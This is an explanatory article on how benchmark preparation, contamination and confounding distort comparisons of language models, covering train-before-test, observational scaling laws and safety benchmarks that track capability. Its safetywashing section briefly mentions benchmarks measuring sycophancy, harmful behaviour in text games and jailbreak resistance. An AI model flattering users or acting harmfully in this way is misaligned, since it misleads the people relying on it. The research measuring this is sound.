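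The same mistake can affect claims about data quality. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the best dataset in the DataComp-LM competition was web text filtered by its resemblance to a popular fine-tuning dataset. Such data may count as "higher quality" partly because it contains more examples of the test task.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also plotted the best accuracy available at each level of compute, before and after November 2023. The improvement was six times smaller once all models had the same preparation. But this measure leaves out improvements in model size. Llama 3 8B, for example, roughly matches Llama 2 70B with similar training compute and about a ninth of the parameters, so it is much cheaper to run.

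Preparing a model for one benchmark can also raise its score on another. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 on "semantic duplicates", which pose the same problem as a benchmark question in different words or with different details. They used duplicates of only half the questions in each benchmark. On the reasoning benchmark MuSR, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on the questions with duplicates in the training data and on those without. Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%, but this is weak evidence that the gain was narrow, because the model was already close to guessing on those puzzles before the training. Training on duplicates of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, raised accuracy on another programming benchmark, HumanEval,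 from 55% to 67%.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably try to include all common tasks in the training data instead of hoping that models will generalise to them. They ask only that developers disclose this, because readers usually take a benchmark score as evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar problems.

### Rankings after equal preparation

If unequal preparation distorts scores, it should also make model rankings differ across benchmarks, since each developer prepares for different tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. In a procedure they call train-before-test, they fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's own training set, then ranked the resulting 1,464 fine-tuned models by benchmark.

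They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. After the fine-tuning, the average τ over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Agreement between the two maths benchmarks rose from a modest 0.55 to 0.84.

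Fine-tuning seems to produce this agreement by revealing differences that already existed between the models, not by making the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each base model predicted new text from Wikipedia and two other sources before any fine-tuning. The resulting rankings agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. For models that developers had tuned to follow instructions, the average τ was only 0.51.

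Two features of the study may make the method look better than it is. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and rankings agree more easily when models are very unequal than when they are similar. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. This was sensible, but it means the results cover only benchmarks on which the procedure works.

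They present train-before-test as a measure of a model's potential, to use alongside ordinary scores. The method might also change developers' behaviour. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game in which developers can spend resources on raising their scores. Under current rules the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies developers choose, at least one could gain by changing only its own. If the organiser tunes every model before testing it, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. This is a mathematical result about an idealised contest, and nobody has yet run a major leaderboard under such rules long enough to see whether developers respond as predicted.

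### Preparing models without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of a substitute can greatly affect scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

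Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the first stage, the model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the expected format. In the second, it answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times. The method treats the most common answer to each question as correct and rewards the model for giving it, so this stage needs no answer key. Neither stage is enough alone. Without the first, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers on a medical benchmark, because the reward required only that its answers agree with each other.

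Because training on the test questions sounds like cheating, even without the answers, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, where they did almost equally well. The method also affected rankings in much the same way as ordinary train-before-test. It raised the correlation between models' results on two maths benchmarks from 0.58 to 0.91. In one comparison, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as a direct test, while fine-tuning on a large training set took 32 times as long. The method doesn't suit programming tasks, because two correct programs may look quite different, which makes a majority vote of little use.

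Wang and Heckel then examined models that researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In published results, variants of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 27 points higher than the base model on average. After the two-stage training, the gap almost disappeared. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on the outputs of a much stronger model, kept its lead. The gap shrank even more for a smaller Llama model. The base version had a published score of 0.6% on MATH-500, and a fine-tuned version had 50%. After both had the same preparation, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%.

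A base model that goes from 0.6% to 40.5% clearly had more mathematical ability than its first score reflected. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But their preparation is reinforcement learning on maths problems, much like the training that produced several of the variants. If such training improves reasoning, it would have improved the base model's reasoning too and closed the gap with the variants in the same way. The preparation used only one solved problem as outside information, which favours their reading but does not prove it. The comparison has other weaknesses. The published scores came from different test set-ups. Wang and Heckel limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which may hold back models that reason at length. Qwen2.5 models may also have seen MATH-500 questions in pretraining.

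None of this work covers the strongest current models. The newest models in the original study, such as Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2, date from the first half of 2024. Zhang and colleagues tested models as recent as Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, and Wang and Heckel tested some small Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. Outsiders can't repeat the procedure on most commercial models because they can't fine-tune them freely.

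Indirect evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of two recent models on 89 programming tasks and on versions with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are consistent with heavy preparation for the original tasks, but they don't measure its effect because the altered tasks may be harder.

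### When the questions themselves leak

Contamination is easier to condemn than task training, but its effect on scores is almost as hard to measure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also documents an extreme case, the base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. After answering a test question, the model often went on to write other questions from the same benchmark, with their answers, although none of them had been in its input. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval and 80% of those in GSM8K, word for word apart from capitals and spacing. When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models.

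The 16.6-point difference counts every question the model had memorised as one it would have failed without the leak, so it is not an estimate of what the leak added. On HumanEval, this lowers the model's score from 100 to under 4, which is a poor measure of how well it can program.

Comparing a model's accuracy on leaked questions with its accuracy on clean ones gives a confounded estimate of the leak's effect, because questions that people copy widely may also be older, better known or easier. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for duplicates of problems from the programming site CodeForces and found that easier problems were more likely to have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 80% of leaked questions right and 60% of clean ones. If the leaked questions are easier and the model would have got 75% of them right anyway, the leak accounts for 5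 points of the 20-point gap and the difference in difficulty accounts for the other 15.

Comparing leaked with unleaked questions can also understate the effect of a leak, because the leak may raise accuracy on both. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the questions in MuSR, its accuracy rose from 66% to 87.9% on those questions and to 87.3% on the rest. The gap between the two halves after training was only 0.6 points, although accuracy had risen by more than 20 points on both.

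A developer who has the training data can remove the leaked material and train again. *FineVision* (2025) did this for models that handle both images and text. Between 2% and 3% of the images in three widely used training collections also appeared in common benchmarks. Retraining without the duplicates lowered scores by 2.7 to 3.7 points for models trained on these collections, and by 1.6 points for a model trained on the FineVision dataset. The figures are useful because the leaks occurred naturally. But removing an image also removes whatever else the model could have learned from it, so part of the drop may be unrelated to recalling test material.

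### Assigning the leak deliberately

Singh's *LeakScale* avoids the confounding by choosing which questions leak, so each of the 2,048 tasks serves as its own control. Each task shows the model a key and four possible values. A private register determines which value belongs to the key, so a model that hasn't seen the leaked answer can only guess. Software inserts the model's choice into a database query or a Python function and runs the code on hidden data. Singh kept a task only if one value passed every hidden test and each of the others failed at least a quarter of them.

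The two models were Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Singh also reworded each task and, separately, renamed the parts of its database or data records to test whether the effect persisted. The table gives accuracy on the original tasks and the effect of exposure in percentage points.

| Model and type of task | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect | Effect after rewording | Effect after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
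| Mistral, database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma, database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

Rewording made almost no difference, while renaming roughly halved the effect in two of the four cases. Developers who look for leaks by searching for identical text may therefore miss some. Spiesberger and colleagues found that no single standard method of this kind removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates they identified. But *LeakScale* is a fairly easy test of whether the effect persists, because the key stayed the same in every version. A model that had learned which value went with which key could answer without using the rest of the wording.

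The experiment shows that exposure can cause higher scores, but the sizes of the effects depend on Singh's choices. The add-ons were trained on each answer in two formats, 32 times each, which is a lot of exposure for a single question. Singh then ran them at between 28% and 44% of full strength, which presumably weakened the effect. These settings differed between the four cases, so the table doesn't show that Gemma is more susceptible than Mistral to leaked database queries. Real benchmarks also contain many questions that a capable model can solve without a leak, so a leak can raise its score less. Real leaks usually occur in pretraining, among far more data.

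To set a more realistic rate of contamination, Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data and estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 examples were semantic duplicates of any given MBPP task. They then fine-tuned three base models on ordinary data with MuSR duplicates added at that rate. Accuracy on MuSR questions without duplicates ended 10 to 11 points higher than after the same training on clean data. Even this experiment is probably not typical. MuSR had no natural duplicates in the data they searched, so they borrowed the rate from a programming benchmark. They also duplicated 125 questions at once, so 5% of the training examples were versions of questions from a single benchmark. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from a decline in the model trained on clean data, which fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes through the data.

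## Can comparing public models show which training choices matter?

Giving models the same fine-tuning can show how much of a gap in their scores comes from preparation for the test, but not which of the developers' other choices helped, such as how much code they put in the training data. Training a new set of large models to find out would be very expensive, so some researchers compare models that developers have already released to find choices associated with higher scores.

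Their usual tool is a regression in which each model is one case. For code, a simple version is:

score = a + b × (code share) + c × log(compute) + noise

The researcher finds the a, b and c that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. The fitted b is the average difference in score between models that used the same compute but differ by one percentage point in code share. This b is also the effect of adding code if, among models with the same compute, code share is unrelated to everything else that affects scores.

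### Predicting scores from other scores

Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the compute that went into training it. Researchers usually fit them to a single model family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. But a family often has only three to five models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined 77 base models from 21 families. One line relating compute to scores would not fit them all, because some developers get more out of the same compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore placed a few general capabilities between compute and scores:

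S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

accuracy on a new task = σ(β · S + α)

S is a short list of capability scores for one model, C is its training compute, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Each family f has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability, while all families share β and α.

They calculated the capability scores from eight benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%.

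To test the equations, Ruan and colleagues fitted them to the 47 models that used no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the results of the other 30. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone, even on tasks where other researchers had reported abilities emerging suddenly. In a separate test, they used only weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance on tasks that require many successive actions. They published their equations in May 2024, checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and found that the predictions were still accurate.

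These impressive forecasts predict scores from other scores, so they need no information about training, such as GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI never disclosed. Ruan and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to study what happens to models after pretraining, and say it doesn't carry over directly to pretraining decisions. One of their claims does sound causal. HumanEval, the programming benchmark, had a large weight in the equation for agent tasks, and they describe programming ability as "driving agent performance". The weight shows that models that program well also tend to perform well as agents. But this could be because developers who care about programming also train their models to use tools, in which case extra training on code might do little for agent performance.

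### Ninety-two models and their ingredients

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, tried to connect scores to training choices directly. They built a database of 92 base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and recorded each model's architecture, number of training tokens and data mix. They also generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model without a prompt and sorted them by type, because many developers don't disclose their training data. For models whose data was known, the share of web-like text in the output correlated at 0.92 with the share in the training data.

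They then trained a predictor built from decision trees, which can pick up thresholds and combinations that a straight line would miss. One version used only the number of parameters and tokens, and another could use all the recorded features. The table gives each version's average error in percentage points, and the error from always guessing the median score.

| Benchmark | Guessing the median | Parameters and tokens | All features |
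|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| MMLU with five worked examples (knowledge) | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

Across all the benchmarks, the extra features reduced the error by between 3% and 28%. On several of them, scale still accounted for most of the total reduction. On GSM8K, for example, parameter and token counts reduced the error by more than 9 points, and all the other features together reduced it by about 1 more.

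Liu and colleagues report p-values as small as 3 × 10⁻²² for these improvements. They repeated the analysis 50 times with different random seeds, always on the same 92 models, so the p-values show that the improvement doesn't depend on a lucky seed. More repetitions would make the p-values smaller without adding any models, and they provide little evidence of how well the predictor would do on a new model family.

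Models with more than about 20 to 25% code in their training data did better on HumanEval but worse on language tasks such as Lambada, so Liu and colleagues suggest 15 to 25% as a compromise. Models that generated more web-like text tended to score lower on TruthfulQA.

The code result is causal only if, among models that are alike in the recorded features, developers' choice of how much code to include is unrelated to anything else that affects scores. This is doubtful for models trained on a lot of code, because their developers are often building a programming tool and may take less care over the rest of the data. Even if the result is causal, the effect depends on what data the code replaced.

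The web result needs a similar assumption about the rest of the data. Liu and colleagues note that recent models trained on synthetic data, such as Microsoft's Phi models, generate more question words. Adding synthetic questions and answers automatically lowers the share of web text, so a benefit from the synthetic data could look like harm from the web text. TruthfulQA scores also vary too little to leave much to explain, since always guessing the median is off by only 3.7 points on average.

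Liu and colleagues are fairly careful about causal claims, which they say need experiments. They ask which decisions are "associated with better downstream performance." They also ran a small experiment, training models of 460 million parameters on different data mixtures, and the results largely agreed with the regression. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15 to 25% was a good compromise between language and programming. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell with more web data as expected, although a more sensitive measure was slightly better at 50% web data than at 30%.

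This is much better evidence for an effect of code than the regression, but only for small models early in training. Liu and colleagues set the training schedule for 100 billion tokens, but each run stopped after 10 billion.

### How families can reverse an effect

A regression across public models can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Consider two families of two models each, with invented numbers:

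| Model | Code share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Family A, first model | 5% | 40 |
| Family A, second model | 10% | 38 |
| Family B, first model | 25% | 60 |
| Family B, second model | 30% | 58 |

A line fitted to all four models rises by 0.92 points for each extra percentage point of code, but within each family the score falls by 0.4 points. Perhaps developer B filters its data better and also uses more code. Filtering quality would then be a confounder, and nobody outside the company can measure it.

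The rising line still predicts scores well. It explains 89% of their variation, and it will keep working for new releases as long as developers with better filtering keep using more code. But if developer A relied on the line and raised its code share from 10% to 30%, it would expect to gain about 18 points. It would instead lose 8 points if the trend within families reflects the effect of code and continues in a straight line.

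Economists deal with this by using fixed effects, which give each family its own starting level:

score = a_family + b × (code share) + noise

This amounts to subtracting the family's average from each model's code share and score. Family A averages 7.5% code and a score of 39, and family B averages 27.5% and 59. After the subtraction, each family has one model with 2.5 points less code than average and a score 1 point above average, and another with 2.5 points more code and a score 1 point below. The estimate of b is therefore −0.4. Family fixed effects remove the influence of everything constant within a family, including unrecorded factors such as the engineers' skill.

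The method uses only comparisons within families, so it needs models in the same family to differ. If a developer uses the same data for every size of model, its family contributes nothing to the estimate for code. Liu and colleagues' database contains one useful set, five models of 220 million parameters that they trained themselves on data that ranged from 0% to 100% code. Fixed effects also can't remove confounders that vary within a family. In the invented example, the second model in each family might be smaller as well as trained on more code.

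*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of model families misleading a comparison. The researchers sorted models into four groups by number of parameters and amount of training data. Small models trained on a lot of data had a noticeably different pattern of scores across benchmarks from the other three groups. After comparing individual base models, the researchers concluded that this difference was a coincidence rather than evidence that the balance between size and data changes what models are good at. The other three groups looked alike only because each mixed base models with very different patterns.

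### How many independent cases are there?

Family resemblance also makes results look more precise than they are. If one model scores higher than its size and data would predict, its siblings probably do too, because they share the same unrecorded advantages. For a training choice that is the same throughout a family, statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as:

effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

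Here n is the number of models, m is the number per family, and ρ is the correlation between models of the same family in the part of the score that the regression doesn't explain. Ruan and colleagues' 77 models come from 21 families, about 3.7 per family. If ρ were 0.8 (an invented figure) and the families were equal in size, the 77 models would provide about as much information as 25 independent ones. Liu and colleagues' database has the same problem. Its 30 smallest models include 11 from the Pythia family and the 5 that Liu and colleagues trained themselves.

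Clustered standard errors, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used when they compared older and newer models, allow for this correlation by treating the family as the independent unit. They usually widen the margin of error but do not change the estimate, so the misleading 0.92 in the invented example would stay the same. They are also unreliable when there are only a few families, however many models each one contains.

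Tests of prediction can have the same problem. If one Pythia model is in the data used to fit a predictor and another is in the data used to test it, the predictor can do well by relying on traits that identify the family. Holding out whole families would make the test harder and give a better estimate of how accurate the predictor will be on a new developer's model.

The problem is worse on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face and open to submissions from anyone. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries and point out that many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, which they call pseudo-replication. They also estimated that the benchmark accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, the contributor who submitted the model for about 9%, and the architecture for only 4%.

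Hardy and colleagues warn against reading the 9% as the effect of particular people, since it reflects differences in data, compute, tuning and documentation. Still, it suggests that someone studying architecture could easily mistake the effect of a contributor's other habits for the effect of a design. As a remedy, they give each contributor a random effect, which treats the contributors' starting levels as draws from a common distribution. This corrects the exaggerated precision and, unlike fixed effects, still uses comparisons between contributors. But it normally assumes that a contributor's starting level is unrelated to the training choice under study. This is false in the invented example because the better developer uses more code.

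### Ingredients that come together

Developers rarely change one training choice at a time. Suppose every developer who uses at least 20% code also adds textbook-style data, and nobody else does. No regression could then separate the two effects, even with thousands of models. If three models were exceptions, the estimate would depend almost entirely on those three and whatever else was unusual about them.

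Liu and colleagues measured the importance of each feature with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features that went into it. When two features nearly always appear together, a decision tree may use only one of them, and only that one will then get credit. Shapley values describe how the predictor works, which may differ from how training works.

Timing adds to the problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different architectures and data mixtures were popular in different periods. Developers also seem to have prepared their models more heavily for benchmarks after late 2023, so any training choice that became popular around then will tend to look better than it is.

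The choice of base model can also be related to the treatment. Jin and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with base models that had used similar pretraining compute. Fine-tuning appeared to raise scores by 13.9 points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and by 3.7 points on hard maths problems, but to lower them by 4.4 points on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. They caution that these are causal effects only if people fine-tune different base models for the same mixture of purposes, an assumption they call "difficult to substantiate in practice". If people who want a maths model prefer to start from Alibaba's Qwen models, which already do well at maths, the estimated effect of fine-tuning will include some of Qwen's advantage.

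### Models that nobody released

Researchers can compare only the models that developers chose to release, and developers are more likely to release good ones. This makes release a collider, so comparing released models can give distorted results even if developers judge models only by their scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models without a certain training ingredient score 40, 50 or 60, depending on the quality of the rest of their training. The ingredient adds 4 points, so models with it score 44, 54 or 64. Developers release only the models that score above 52. Outsiders therefore see one model without the ingredient, which scored 60, and two with it, which scored 54 and 64 and average 59. The ingredient appears to lower scores by 1 point because a model without it had to be better in other ways to be released.

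Liu and colleagues tried to check for a related problem, selective reporting, using a method from medicine and economics for combining published studies. The method tests whether noisier results show larger effects, which can be a sign that people reported noisy results only when they looked good. After correcting for this pattern, they found that three popular architectural choices had small positive associations with accuracy, between about 1.5 and 3.4 points, and the others were near zero.

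That is only weak reassurance. The check used about six benchmarks for each feature instead of separate studies, and all were measured on much the same models, so it could reveal little about which models developers held back. Liu and colleagues themselves describe models that nobody trained or reported as "inherently unobservable". It would help if developers published the results of their failed runs, or at least said how many there were.

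The Open LLM Leaderboard is less selective, and some of its fine-tuned models score worse than their base models. This makes it useful for studying fine-tuning, but researchers can reintroduce selection by removing the bad results. When Jin and colleagues dropped models whose average score was below that of their base model, the overall pattern remained, but their causal model fitted the data less well. They attribute the worse fit to reduced variation in some scores. Selection on the outcome could also have distorted the relationships between scores, but their analysis doesn't separate the two explanations.

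### Separating size from ability

Researchers also compare public models to try to identify the abilities behind their scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis, which psychologists use to study human intelligence, to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. It found three factors, which account for 82% of the variation in scores, according to Ruan and colleagues.

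Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factors of this kind often stand in for model size. Factor analysis of human test results includes only the scores and the hidden abilities, which is reasonable because people have no equivalent of a parameter count. But size affects almost every score a language model gets, so two tests may be closely correlated even if they have nothing else in common, and the analysis will report that correlation as a general ability. Kearns's argument can be interpreted as treating size as a confounder.

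Differences in model size can make a benchmark look more valid than it is. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), scores on a good test should correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities and only with those. But if larger models do better at everything, scores on a reasoning test will correlate with scores on other reasoning tests whether or not it measures reasoning.

Kearns makes a similar objection to observational scaling laws, whose first component also tends to track model size. These laws also rely on principal component analysis, which doesn't account for measurement error, so mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can end up in the capability scores. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, assumes that size influences abilities, that abilities influence scores, and that each score contains some error. On Open LLM Leaderboard data, it removed the dominant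 factor that had tracked size and, after adjusting for complexity, fitted better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

It makes sense to put size before ability, because developers choose a model's size before they train it. But developers also tend to give larger models more data, compute and attention, so the estimated effect of size may include the effects of these other factors, even when the fit is better.

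Hardy and colleagues show how much the apparent benefit of model size can vary. Using ordinary benchmark scores, they compared the square of the average benefit with how much it varied between benchmarks, architectures, contributors and types of tuning. The two were almost equal, which gives a reliability of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they instead estimated a general ability behind all the scores and controlled for contributor and type of tuning, the relationship between that ability and size had a reliability of 0.97, though this figure was calculated somewhat differently. Once they accounted for general ability, size made almost no further difference on BBH, a collection of hard and varied tasks, but it still helped on MMLU-Pro.

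### Does one ability lead to another?

Jin and colleagues tried to work out which abilities cause which. They treated the base model as a common cause of all abilities and compared models fine-tuned from the same base. This has the same purpose as family fixed effects, since pretraining is then constant within each group. Their data covered more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, but the causal diagram is based on groups from only four base models: the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, and the 8B versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

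In the diagram, general problem-solving ability affects instruction following, and both affect advanced mathematics. An arrow from one ability to another means that training that improves the first also tends to improve the second.

The method uses an asymmetry in the data to infer which ability affects which. If instruction following helps with maths, whatever makes some models better at following instructions should also make them better at maths, but a factor that acts directly only on maths should not affect instruction following. Jin and colleagues looked for independent sources of variation within each group, then for a causal ordering of three abilities that fitted all four groups. They assumed that the relationships are linear and that abilities translate into benchmark scores in the same way for every base model.

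The sources of variation must also be close to independent, which is a demanding assumption. If a popular fine-tuning dataset contains both careful instructions and maths problems, it will directly improve both instruction following and maths. Comparing models with the same base doesn't remove this confounder, because it differs between them. The method also assumes that every pair of abilities has a causal link, so the existence of an ordering is not a discovery in itself. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive.

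The factor labels may also mislead. The "instruction following" factor is a mixture of scores, with a weight of 0.93 on IFEval and 0.77 on the maths benchmark, so it would correlate somewhat with maths even if IFEval and maths scores were unrelated.

The results also depend on the choice of base models. Jin and colleagues used four and left out a fifth, Qwen2-7B, because the diagram fitted better without it. When they added two smaller models to the original four, the first factor changed from general ability into something like a trade-off between general reasoning and specialised skills, but the link from instruction following to maths remained.

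They tested that link experimentally by fine-tuning four base models on IFEval's own prompts, with answers written by GPT-4, and measuring the effect on maths. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | Maths before | Maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 50 | 23 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 | 55 | 29 | 32 |
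| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 63 | 13 | 12 |

Jin and colleagues regard the results as support for the link and note that it has more weight for Qwen than for Llama in their diagram. The gains for the two Qwen models fit the diagram. But Llama-3-8B, which is also in the diagram, didn't improve at maths despite gaining 38 points on IFEval. Gemma didn't improve either, though it was not one of the four base models behind the diagram. Llama may have been too weak at maths for better instruction following to help.

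Training on IFEval's own prompts also makes the test harder to interpret. The models may have learned to do well on IFEval without becoming much better at following instructions in general. If so, the experiment barely changed the ability it was meant to change. A stronger test would train on different instructions. It would also use several runs for each base model, since the maths gains were only 3 to 5 points.

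There is even less experimental evidence for the effects of general ability. Jin and colleagues tried to raise it by fine-tuning on BBH, but BBH scores barely improved, so they could not tell whether raising general ability would also improve instruction following or maths.

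## Which variables should be controlled for, and which should not?

Researchers comparing public models can add any recorded variable to the regression, but some control variables introduce errors. Which ones to use depends on the causal diagram. Researchers should control for confounders (common causes) but never for colliders (common effects), and they should leave mediators out if they want the treatment's total effect, which includes the part that passes through the mediators.

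Correlations can't show which kind a variable is, because all three kinds can correlate with both treatment and outcome. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* criticises psychologists for overlooking this when they study how well people judge their own performance. They often equalise performance on the task, by adjusting its difficulty or by statistical control, and assume that any remaining difference must come from self-judgement. The article warns that controlling for a variable just because it correlates with the effect of interest may add bias instead of removing it. AI researchers take a similar risk when they control for a model's capability before judging its safety.

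Researchers also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a confounder too easily. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* quotes a medical study in which researchers ruled out most differences between patients in different countries as confounders because those differences were not significantly associated with the outcome. But an association can be non-significant simply because the sample is small, and samples of AI models often contain only 20 or 30 cases.

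### Safety scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examines whether benchmarks that developers present as safety tests mostly measure general capability. If they do, a developer can "safetywash" by training a larger model and advertising its higher score as progress on safety.

They first gave each model a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis, as Ruan and colleagues did for their scaling laws, and kept only the first component:

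capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is a model's rescaled score on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight. For 26 chat models, the resulting capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher is safer. The table shows some of the results.

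| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
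| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table are at least as closely tied to capability as a typical capability test. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability.

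These correlations suggest that if developers keep making models more capable in the same way, scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA will rise without any special work on safety. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers may do better to work on problems that scaling won't solve. But a safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more medicine may give fewer dangerous answers, which benefits patients whether or not the improvement counts as safety research. The sample also ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024, and such a wide range can inflate the correlations.

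Researchers can sometimes design a test so that capability affects the score less. Tests of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, are one example. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days when they announce a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, because it combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy.

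MASK, a later benchmark, does something similar for honesty by separating it from accuracy. According to *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, honesty is not highly correlated with capability, and larger models are not necessarily more honest. MASK is now one of six tests in a risk index described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The index also covers MACHIAVELLI, jailbreaks and miscalibration, for which Ren and colleagues had found low or negative correlations with capability.

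### The same data with two meanings

None of this tells a researcher whether to control for capability when testing a safety method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained with some method average 7 points higher on a safety benchmark and 10 points higher on a capability index. Suppose also that among models with the same training, each extra point of capability goes with half a point of safety. Controlling for capability then leaves:

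7 − (0.5 × 10) = 2 points

The same data and regression are consistent with two explanations of why the models that used the method are 10 points more capable. If the strongest developers adopted the method first, their models may have been that much more capable before they used it. Capability is then a confounder, and the method's effect is 2 points. But the method may instead have made the models more capable by teaching them to check their reasoning, in which case capability is a mediator and the method's total effect is 7 points.

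A developer deciding whether to use a method of the second kind should look at the 7 points. The 2 points are for someone asking whether the method improves safety more than an equal gain in capability from other sources would. Using the 2 points this way also requires assuming that nothing missing from the regression affects both capability and safety.

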